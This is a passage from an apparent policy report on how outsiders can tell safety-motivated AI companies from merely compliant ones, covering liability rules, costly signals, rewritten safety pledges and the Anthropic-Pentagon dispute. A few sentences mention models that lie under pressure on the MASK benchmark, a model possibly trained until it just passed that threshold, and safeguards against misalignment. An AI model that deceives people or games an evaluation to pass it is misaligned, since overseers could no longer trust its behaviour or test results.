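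For well-behaved distributions, Bénabou and Tirole conclude that incentives should be strongest for modal behaviour, where social pressure is weakest. By that reasoning, fines would do the most good for safety tests that roughly half the industry runs. Companies' mistakes complicate this because they reduce the stigma of skipping a test. In the table, the gap between the estimates for a company that tests and one that skips narrows from 61 percentage points without a penalty to 16 with a heavy one, so a company that cares about its reputation has less and less to gain by testing.

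The size of a fine may also change the prior. If legislators know the industry better than the public does, a harsh penalty suggests that they expect few companies to act without it, and an outsider might reasonably start below 30%. But it might instead mean that they think the danger is large. Bénabou and Tirole find that a lawmaker should soften the law to signal that people are willing to contribute, and toughen it to signal that the harm is serious. An AI safety law could send both signals at once, and outsiders would have trouble telling which was intended.

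Some of the model's predictions have held up, including that compliance recovers slowly after a norm has been weakened. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Besley, Jensen and Persson on local taxes in England and Wales, which 97% of people initially paid. An unpopular poll tax, in force from 1990 to 1993, raised evasion to about 15%. Evasion then fell slowly, and in 2009, long after the old type of tax had returned, it was still above its original level.

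### The day-care fine and later evidence

In Bénabou and Tirole's basic model, a fine can weaken the reputational motive but cannot make conduct worse overall. It can do so only if people also differ in some further respect, such as how much they value money. The most famous evidence that a fine can make conduct worse comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late.

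Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten day-care centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres, and the other four were controls. A parent who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time), which the centre added to a monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17 the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

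| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini prefer to explain this by what parents learned from the fine. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could fear that the centre might eventually do something drastic, such as expelling the child. They inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after it ended. The steady rise in late pick-ups over the first few weeks fits this account, since parents seem to have been testing how far they could go. Moore's corruption thesis would suggest instead that the fine destroyed the parents' consideration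 for the teachers, but Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation does not require any such change.

This explanation applies to companies more easily than the one about lost goodwill. A board that vaguely fears ruin after a safety scandal might relax on reading that a violation costs at most $1 million. But Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness, and their experiment involved only ten centres in one part of one city.

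Later research has found crowding out, in which an incentive displaces people's other reasons for acting well, in some settings but not in others. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives commonly either weaken or reinforce social motives. In IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review mainly of research on blood donation, the negative findings came mostly from surveys and laboratories, while studies of people who did not know they were being watched mostly found that incentives work. The Haifa parents are an exception, because Gneezy and Rustichini found a negative effect in real behaviour.

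The evidence also conflicts on what happens after an incentive ends, which matters for what companies would do if a safety law lapsed. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* pooled experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other resource users made 44,540 conservation decisions. On average, payments increased conservation and did no lasting harm to it after they stopped. But *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) describes eight laboratory experiments on working relationships in which incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the experimenters removed them.

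How a penalty is framed seems to matter too. In *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024), people could take money from another participant. Charging a fee beforehand reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same amount afterwards had no significant overall effect. If people behaved worse because bad behaviour had a price, the fee should have done more harm than the fine. In an experiment in *Law and Norms* (2019), people could profit by imposing losses on others. A liability rule made participants give more weight to harm they would not have to pay for, even when it was too weakly enforced to deter anyone.

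Companies may be less prone to crowding out than blood donors, because their safety work usually benefits them as well as the public. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup argue in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* that crowding out is unlikely for acts with mixed motives, and their main example is vaccination. Because vaccination protects the people who get it as well as others, it isn't clear evidence of generosity even when unpaid, so a payment does little to weaken that evidence.

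The closest evidence from real companies comes from India, which in 2014 began requiring companies above a certain size to spend at least 2% of their average profits on social causes. According to Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), companies that had voluntarily spent more than that cut their spending by 33%. One executive said that giving had once built the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance". The study behind these figures, Rajgopal and Tantri's *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2023), found that companies that had given voluntarily increased their advertising, probably to make up for the lost signal.

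This looks like pooling at the legal minimum, but it also casts doubt on the motives behind the earlier giving. A company that gave for the sake of the causes had no obvious reason to give less once its rivals had to give too, unless it thought the causes now had enough money. Those that cut back were probably giving partly for reputation, so by the working test for motive they had never been wholly sincere. The mandate therefore hid the motives of companies that settled at 2%, but it made giving more than 2% stronger evidence of sincerity.

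### What each liability rule leaves visible

What a liability rule hides about a company's motives depends on where a self-interested company would stop spending on safety. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If courts catch every harm and the company can always pay, Brayfield will buy any precaution that costs less than the damages it prevents. Aldmoor will buy the same precautions, so an outsider can learn about motives only from precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, which are rarely worth buying.

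Under negligence, a company pays only if it fell short of a standard of care. If the standard is fixed and clear, Brayfield meets it and stops. Care beyond the standard then distinguishes the two companies, unless customers are paying for it. A safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it completes a list of steps, has a similar effect, but it also gives Brayfield a reason to move money from unlisted precautions to listed ones, even if the unlisted ones would prevent more harm.

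A negligence verdict is also stronger evidence of a company's motives than a payment under strict liability. Suppose that over ten years courts find 3% of safety-motivated companies and 12% of merely compliant ones negligent. A verdict against a company then lowers the estimated probability that it is safety-motivated from 30% to 10%. Under strict liability, careful companies that were unlucky also have to pay. If 10% of safety-motivated companies and 15% of merely compliant ones have to pay, a payment lowers the probability only to 22%.

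*Legal Liability when Individuals Have Moral Concerns* (Deffains and Fluet, 2013) shows that without liability, causing harm damages a person's image because it suggests a lack of concern. Perfectly enforced liability crowds out this informal deterrent, but enforcement is seldom perfect. *The Role of Social Image Concerns in the Design of Legal Regimes* (Deffains and Fluet, 2013) examines cases in which victims do not always sue or the injurer cannot pay in full, and finds that fault-based rules generally make better use of people's wish to look good than strict liability does. *Social Norms and Legal Design* (Deffains and Fluet, 2015) reaches a similar result for offences punished by fines, as long as judging fault is not too expensive. That condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, where experts disagree about what adequate testing involves.

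A company's assets limit how much it can pay under any kind of liability. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a study of markets for expert services, traces this point to the legal economist Steven Shavell, who showed in 1986 that the effective limit is the money a court can collect, however much it awards. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and $50 million of extra security would cut its probability from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The public would avoid $100 million in expected damage, but a company worth $10 billion would avoid only $10 million in expected payments, so Brayfield wouldn't buy the security. If Aldmoor did, that would suggest it cares about more than its own liability, but only because the law deters so poorly here.

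Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this AI's judgment-proof problem. To show its scale, he cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. He proposes that when one AI company cannot pay all the damages from a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest in proportion to how risky each is. The companies would then have a reason to watch one another. If this worked, some precautions that now reveal a company's concern for safety would simply be in its self-interest.

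| Rule | Where a merely compliant company stops | What still reveals concern |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, fully enforced | When another precaution would cost more than the damages it averts | Almost nothing worth buying |
| Negligence with a fixed standard | At the standard | Care beyond the standard |
| Safe harbour | At the end of the list | Precautions that are not on the list |
| Liability limited by assets | At harms it could afford to pay for | Precautions against larger harms |

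### When a weak rule makes products less safe

AI products usually involve several companies, so a rule for one company can change what another does. This complicates the case for a light rule as a compromise that deters some companies and leaves the others visible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer invests in safety, the specialist adds to it, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety.

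A numerical example shows how a weak rule backfires. Each unit of final safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2. Each company earns 4 in revenue, pays 1 in costs and keeps 3.

Now a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver safety of at least 1.8. The developer can stop doing safety work, because the specialist will still have to reach 1.8. The developer's profit is then half of the revenue of 7.2, or 3.6, up from 3 before the law. The specialist adds all 1.8 units and is left with 0.36. Safety has fallen from 2 to 1.8, but an inspector who visited only the specialist would think the law had succeeded, because the specialist is doing nearly twice as much safety work as before.

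Rules for both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach 1.1 and the specialist must deliver 2.2, each adds 1.1 units, safety rises above its unregulated level, and each company earns 3.19. Both gain because the law commits each to effort that benefits the other. Laufer and colleagues find that well-placed rules can also do this in their more general model, which includes performance as well as safety.

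Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, several specialists compete, and they bargain with the developer over its fee after it has invested in safety. Minimum standards for either level raise safety investment, although strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Neither result establishes what would happen with frontier AI. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies but not catastrophes, and neither paper tests its predictions on real companies.

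Both models assume that companies care only about profit. A safety-motivated developer would have a reason to keep investing in safety even after the law made its customers responsible for it. A rule that applied only to specialists might therefore show which of the developers supplying them are safety-motivated, but it would be a dangerous test.

### Pledges to pay for harm

A company can also offer to pay for harm that the law would not make it pay for. Such a pledge is one of several costly signals, acts that a merely compliant company would find too expensive to copy. Economists have long understood warranties as signals of this kind, because a promise to repair a product costs less for a company whose products seldom break.

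Suppose Aldmoor's model has a 1% chance of causing a certain kind of harm this year and Brayfield's has a 5% chance, and that customers' trust is worth $2 million to either company. A pledge to pay $100 million if the harm occurs would cost Aldmoor $1 million on average and Brayfield $5 million. Only Aldmoor would make the pledge, so it separates the two companies. Any amount between $40 million and $200 million would also separate them. Below $40 million, Brayfield could profitably copy Aldmoor, and above $200 million, even Aldmoor would lose money.

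A company's assets limit this signal too. If a court could reach only $30 million of each company's assets, a promise of $100 million is worth only $30 million. The pledge then costs Brayfield $1.5 million on average and earns it $2 million, so both companies make it and customers can't use it to tell them apart. No AI company has enough assets to cover harms on the scale of a pandemic, so pledges to pay for such harms have the same problem.

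*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) describes further limits that come from the law. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, studies professionals who use AI and want to prove that they can still catch its mistakes. A small pledge to pay damages is worthless if suing costs more than the client would recover, and courts may strike down a very large one as a penalty. If the state or an insurance pool pays the damages, the pledge costs the professional nothing and so reveals nothing about their ability. If the law sets a minimum liability for everyone, pledging that minimum doesn't distinguish anyone. In Bauer's model, the least capable professionals may therefore all pledge nothing and the most capable may all pledge the legal maximum, so pledges vary with ability only among those in between.

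The rule against penalties matters most when fault is hard to prove. A client who can prove it only half the time needs a pledge of twice the loss to be fully covered on average, and a court may refuse to enforce the amount above the loss. Bauer examined ten combinations of occupation and common-law jurisdiction and estimated that only two, British software development and British auditing, would allow a large enough pledge. These estimates are calibrations rather than measurements, and Bauer does not claim that they show the effect of any particular law. They do suggest an alternative, which is to make fault easier to prove by keeping detailed logs and audit trails. An AI company could also keep such records, but one that merely complies might hesitate because they could help its future opponents in court.

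Even a successful pledge is better evidence of low risk than of good motives. A skilled company that cares only about money could make one and profit from it. Once the pledge is in force, it also works like a private fine, because it gives the company a $100 million selfish reason to be careful.

### Adding up evidence and deciding whom to trust

No single observation is likely to settle which type a company is, so an assessor has to combine several. If the observations are independent within each type of company, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three observations with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This raises the odds from a prior of 0.43 to 3.43, and the estimated probability from 30% to 77%.

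Evidence about companies is often less independent than it looks. If a company publishes a safety policy, a newspaper praises the policy, and a rating agency awards points for it, all three observations reflect the same fact. An assessor should count that fact once, which raises the estimate only to 46%. Counting it three times would make the estimate 31 percentage points too high. When observations only partly overlap, the assessor should ask how much a new one adds among companies that already have the earlier ones. Suppose that, among companies that have published a policy, a good rating is only 1.2 times as likely for those motivated by safety as for those that merely comply. The assessor should then use a ratio of 1.2, which raises the estimate from 46% to 51%.

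Using several AI reviewers can create the same problem. *Three Ceilings* cites an audit that found hidden dependencies among eighteen models from six families, caused by shared training data and similar methods. If three models approve of a company's safety report, they may be making the same mistake.

How high the estimate should be before anyone acts on it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to accept a company's report without an inspection. If the company is safety-motivated, accepting the report saves S, the cost of an unnecessary inspection. If it isn't, accepting the report leads to harm L that an inspection would have prevented. If p is the probability that the company is safety-motivated, accepting the report is better on average when p × S is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that p must exceed L/(L + S). If L is nine times S,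 p must exceed 90%.

Starting from 30%, the regulator would need a combined likelihood ratio of 21 to reach 90%. Two voluntary precautions with a ratio of 4.5 each give a combined ratio of 20.25, which raises the probability to only 89.7%. Five independent observations with a ratio of 2 each would be enough. Under the heavy penalty, where each precaution has a ratio of 1.03, the regulator would need 98 independent precautions, more than any company has to show.

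The level of confidence needed to trust a company's motives depends on the decision. A customer choosing between two chatbots, who would lose about as much by trusting wrongly as they would save by trusting rightly, needs to be only 50% confident. If the loss from trusting wrongly could be 999 times the saving from trusting rightly, the threshold is 99.9%. Reaching it from 30% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 2,331, or twelve independent observations that each have a ratio of 2. Few assessors will have that much evidence about a company's motives, so for the most serious dangers a regulator should inspect every company, including those it has good reason to think sincere.

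## Choices that cost the company: which ones tell the two kinds of firm apart

An assessor can learn little about a company's motives from compulsory safety tests, so they have to look at decisions that no rule required, especially expensive ones such as Aldmoor's three-week delay. But companies do expensive things for many reasons, and an assessor has to consider other explanations for the delay before attributing it to concern for safety.

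### How to judge a costly choice

The procedure is to find a decision that no rule required, estimate what it cost the company, list the selfish reasons that could also explain it, and check whether the company stuck to it when the cost rose.

Telling whether a precaution was voluntary takes some legal reading, because SB 53 may make it compulsory if the company once promised it in its framework. Aldmoor's framework did not require the delay. Timing also matters, since a company that starts testing a month before a bill passes is probably just preparing for the law.

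The cost of a delay depends on what rivals do. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), points out that AI companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves less time to do so. Suppose Aldmoor expects to earn $50 million a week for 24 weeks, until a competitor releases something better. A three-week delay costs $150 million if the competitor's date is fixed, but if the competitor is late too and customers wait, Aldmoor eventually gets most of that money. The loss that matters for judging motive is the one managers expected when they made the choice, which a budget or board paper may record.

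Aldmoor might have had selfish reasons to wait. Perhaps it lacked the chips to serve new customers, wanted to avoid launching in the same week as a rival, or feared a lawsuit. Each of these reasons would leave other evidence. A company short of chips, for example, would probably also have limited its existing customers, and would have launched once the chips arrived. If the selfish reasons we can't rule out this way were worth $60 million to Aldmoor, concern for safety has to explain the other $90 million that waiting cost.

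Some choices are also easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how AI companies show good intentions, discusses how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for. A delay would be easy to fake, because a company can announce that it has postponed a release date that nobody outside the company knew about.

The last step is to estimate how much money a company would give up for safety. Suppose a rival launches a similar model in the second week and Aldmoor's expected loss from waiting doubles to $300 million. If Aldmoor still waits, it cares more about safety than the first estimate suggested. If it stops waiting, it may still have cared, but only up to a loss somewhere between $150 million and $300 million. Most companies have such a limit, and an assessor learns more from estimating it roughly than from asking whether the company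 is sincere.

### Evidence from fourteen pulp mills

Some of the best evidence that managers' attitudes predict conduct beyond the legal minimum comes from pulp mills. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) studied 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington State and Georgia. Pulp mills must measure how much they pollute rivers, so the researchers could compare what managers told them with those measurements.

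The three researchers interviewed environmental managers at every mill, and mill managers at most, about what they were proudest of, what still needed doing and why nobody had done it yet. At many mills they also talked to head offices, regulators or activists. They found that managers' accounts of particular decisions were a better guide to attitudes than general statements. They looked at how actively each mill sought out environmental information, how it responded to what it learned, and how far it had built good practice into its routines. They could not agree on a single score for each mill, but they largely agreed when they sorted the mills into five types. They settled on these measures before analysing the pollution data.

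No mill belonged to the worst type, the Environmental Laggards, which comply only to avoid enforcement. The averages below are for the other four types in 1998–1999. Biological oxygen demand (BOD) is the standard measure of organic pollution in water. The spill figures cover only the seven American mills.

| Type | Attitude to the rules | BOD (kg a day) | Suspended solids (kg a day) | Chemical spills a year |
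|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Believer | Goes beyond them, partly on principle | 1,288 | 4,510 | 0 |
| Environmental Strategist | Goes beyond them when it should pay in the long run | 2,304 | 3,439 | 1.5 |
| Committed Complier | Meets them reliably and lets the law set the agenda | 3,607 | 6,155 | 3.5 |
| Reluctant Complier | Aims for the minimum and cuts corners unless watched | 4,726 | 7,212 | 3 |

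All the mills generally met their permits. Nine North American mills for which the researchers had permit limits discharged, on average, only 38% of the BOD their permits allowed. The law therefore explains little about why some mills were so much cleaner than others. Emissions also did not differ consistently between jurisdictions, although American regulators had a reputation for being quicker to punish.

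The correlation between management type and BOD was 0.76, so type alone statistically accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlations for the other two pollutants were weaker, between 0.55 and 0.66. With so few mills, Kagan and colleagues could not separate the effect of attitude from other causes, including money. Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s tended to have more committed managers by the end of the decade. The researchers had also picked three of the mills for their reputation for excellence and judged attitudes partly by what managers had done, so some of the correlation may come from the study's design.

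The top two rows matter most for assessing motives. Strategists exceed the legal minimum because they expect to profit from a good reputation, so in this report's terms they are closer to merely compliant than to safety-motivated. They did worse than the True Believers on BOD and spills but better on suspended solids. The solids result is largely due to one True Believer mill in New Zealand, which had the second-highest solids figure in the sample. Going beyond the law therefore distinguishes both groups from the compliers more clearly than from each other.

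Outside pressure can also make a company behave well without conviction. One Committed Complier in British Columbia had the second-lowest BOD in the sample. Motorists could see the mill from a nearby highway, its managers remembered dramatic protests there, and it had a newer treatment plant than most American mills because its province had required one later. The researchers call such pressure a mill's "social license". An AI company in the public eye faces similar pressure, so its good conduct is weaker evidence of conviction than that of a company nobody watches.

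Even True Believers would accept only so much financial loss. One spent $1 billion on new facilities and began making pulp without chlorine, but the paper was cream-coloured and expensive, and mounting losses forced the mill to resume using some chlorine. It was still among the cleanest mills in the study, so an assessor who looked only at the retreat would have misjudged it.

Researchers could conduct similar interviews at AI companies if the companies let them in, though this would take long visits and promises of confidentiality. But nobody can yet measure how dangerous an AI company's conduct is the way they can measure effluent in kilograms a day, so researchers couldn't check as neatly whether managers' stories predict that conduct.

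### Four ways to pay for credibility

Scholars of international relations study a similar problem when they ask how one government can convince another of its intentions. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies their ideas to AI. It describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct can change that cost. The table below uses CSET's examples and adds a last column on how a merely compliant company might imitate each.

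| Signal | When the sender pays | Example | How to imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Word the promise loosely, or change it before it bites |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | A large investment in testing facilities | Build facilities that the business needs anyway |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever happens next | Continuing verification of AI systems | Stop paying when attention moves on |
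| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Research into more interpretable models | Choose research that also improves the product |

CSET calls a signal costly if the sender will lose something by backing down. Such a signal is good evidence of what a company will do but, as with pledges to pay for harm, it can be poor evidence of why. When a company ties its hands with a promise, the evidence of its motive is therefore its decision to make the promise, if it could have refused without loss. Instalment costs are more useful for the last step of the procedure because the company has to choose again each time an instalment falls due.

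Audiences do not always respond sensibly to these differences. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) found in experiments that all four kinds of cost can make a sender more credible when they are high, but that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. People may therefore give the most credit per dollar to the signal that is cheapest for a selfish company.

### The brief that reached OpenAI's board

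*Decoding Intentions* also used these categories to compare OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and testing, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the brief counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the brief praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere.

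Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, met her to discuss it, according to an email that The New York Times saw and Futurism described. The Decoder, summarising an article in The New Yorker, reports that Altman then spoke to directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023. Pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought him back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

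The dispute probably had deeper causes than the brief. Axios (2023) called the brief "one source of tension". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), thought it was a pretext for expelling Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority and let him appoint friendly directors. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified about the firing in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Click2Houston, 2026). McCauley spoke of resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

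Altman's reaction to the brief is weak evidence about OpenAI's concern for safety, because a chief executive could reasonably object to a director publicly praising a competitor. Trying to remove her over it would be harder to defend. The episode shows why insiders rarely publish such comparisons.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is also weaker evidence of safety motivation than the brief's praise suggests. No rule required the delay, and it gave ChatGPT a head start that proved very valuable. But Anthropic was then a young company with no consumer business, and it may not have expected to lose much. It released Claude once ChatGPT was out, so we don't know whether it would have kept waiting while a rival took the market.

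### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic made a choice that became more costly. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

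On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department then ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

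On a generous reading, Anthropic accepted a growing loss to keep two limits that mainly protect other people. No law required the limits, and the government was pressing hard against them. The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's reported annual revenue at the time, but the ban on contractors put far more business at risk, and Anthropic was still fighting seven months later.

Selfish reasons could plausibly explain the refusal if it cost Anthropic only one contract, but they became less plausible once the government told every defence contractor to stop using the product for its defence work. The refusal may have pleased customers and employees who dislike military work, and it kept the company away from weapons whose failures could have ruined its reputation. Anthropic may also have expected to win in court or settle, in which case it foresaw a smaller loss than it suffered.

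This is probably the strongest recent evidence of motive at any AI company, but it concerns restrictions on what customers may do. A company can refuse to loosen those restrictions and still rush its testing for biological weapons risks.

The courts did not try to settle the question of motive. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the statute behind it covers sabotage by an adversary, not a contractor's good-faith enforcement of its terms. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

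Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If the majority's reading stands, suppliers will know that good motives are no defence when they set such limits. Fewer will set them, though an observer could infer more about the motives of any that did.

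### Promises that companies rewrote or stepped around

In the same month that it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher reports this change, made in version 3.0 of the policy, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on tracking by the watchdog group the Midas Project.

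Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". His colleague Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

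On a generous view, Anthropic was being honest. A company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to fudge the tests that would trigger it. Thomas (2026) goes further in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, arguing that competition left the company no choice.

The sceptical view is that Anthropic bound itself with the promise, then released itself when keeping it began to look expensive. For years the company had a reputation for being willing to pause, without ever having to bear the cost of a pause. Observers who raised their opinion of Anthropic because of the old policy should now reverse most of that increase. They should not lower their opinion much further, because a safety-motivated company that thought pausing alone would be useless might well have made the same change.

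Gallagher's more damaging point is that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but, just before the law took effect, published a separate and much thinner framework to satisfy it. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, where Anthropic can break or drop them without legal penalty. Any company's lawyers might advise this, so it is weak evidence of motive by itself, but assessors can watch whether Anthropic keeps the precautions it promises only in that policy.

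In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Because all four companies did this, their retreat is better evidence about competition than about any one of them.

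A company can also leave its wording unchanged and dispute what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

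Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". That month it updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had done more. In both cases the company interpreted its own rule in a way that allowed the release, and no outside body could overrule it.

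xAI's promise was harder to misread. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models under pressure contradict what they believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company explained that the threshold did not apply to a model for writing code.

That explanation has some merit, since programmers rarely ask a coding assistant the kind of question that MASK contains. But xAI made the exception only when it needed one, and Gallagher notes that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent. Honouring the threshold would have meant delaying one specialised product, a small sacrifice compared with the pause that Anthropic had promised. Breaking an easy promise within a week is stronger evidence of indifference than abandoning a hard one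 after years. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. That could be chance, or the company may have trained the model until it passed.

### Withheld models, training pauses and calls to slow down

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic shared it only with selected partners, to let defenders prepare.

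Anthropic lost revenue by not selling its most capable model to the public, but it gained partners, a great deal of attention and some protection from blame for attacks that a public release might have enabled. A merely compliant company could have made the same choice for those benefits. The choice becomes better evidence of which kind of company Anthropic is once a rival offers similar abilities to everybody, because Anthropic then loses more customers and its restraint protects the public less.

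Pauses in training are harder to judge than withheld models because outsiders cannot see them. Suppose Aldmoor announces that it has stopped a training run for a month over safety concerns, and that its chips would otherwise have earned $100 million. If Aldmoor earns $80 million by using the chips to serve customers or train something else, the pause costs only $20 million. The run may also have been failing for technical reasons. An assessor would want records of what the chips did that month, when someone first raised the concern, and the conditions for restarting. If Aldmoor set those conditions beforehand and kept to them after a rival moved ahead, the pause would be good evidence that safety motivated it.

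A company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to develop AI capabilities more slowly. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN. More than a thousand OpenAI employees, along with Amodei and other leaders, signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" development. The letter acknowledged how hard it is for any company or country to slow down alone, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*.

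On a generous reading, a company that fears disaster but cannot prevent it by stopping alone should ask for a rule that binds everybody. It may not be free to arrange a slowdown privately, because rivals who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.

A purely selfish company could also want a slowdown. Suppose Aldmoor and Brayfield each spend $10 billion a year on training and split the market evenly. If both halve their spending, they still split the market, and each saves $5 billion a year. A slowdown would also protect today's leaders from challengers who are catching up.

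Trump raised a different doubt, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would bankrupt them. He also dismissed the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax". Taken literally, his question favours the executives, since people do not usually ask for their own ruin out of self-interest. But the regulation would ruin them only if it were strongly implemented, and executives who expect Congress to do little risk little by asking. Their calls would be better evidence if the executives backed a specific bill that would hurt their own company more than its rivals, or slowed down a little before anyone made them.

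### Whether a safety-motivated company can stay at the frontier

Some critics think this search is futile. As Gallagher recounts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that the economics of frontier AI leave companies little choice but to maximise profit. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, which only large investors and computing providers can supply, and they will not back a company that might shelve the model for reasons of conscience. A safety-motivated company must therefore behave like any other or fall behind, and Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits that prediction well.

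Investors are much more likely to prevent large sacrifices than small ones, because they cannot monitor every decision and they tolerate some costs in a company that is otherwise doing well. If Aldmoor earns $10 billion a year and its backers would overlook a loss of 5%, it can give up $500 million a year for safety. At $50 million a week, a three-week delay would cost $150 million and stay within that limit, but a six-month halt would cost $1.3 billion and exceed it. An assessor should look for sacrifices small enough for investors to tolerate, and conclude little from the absence of larger ones.

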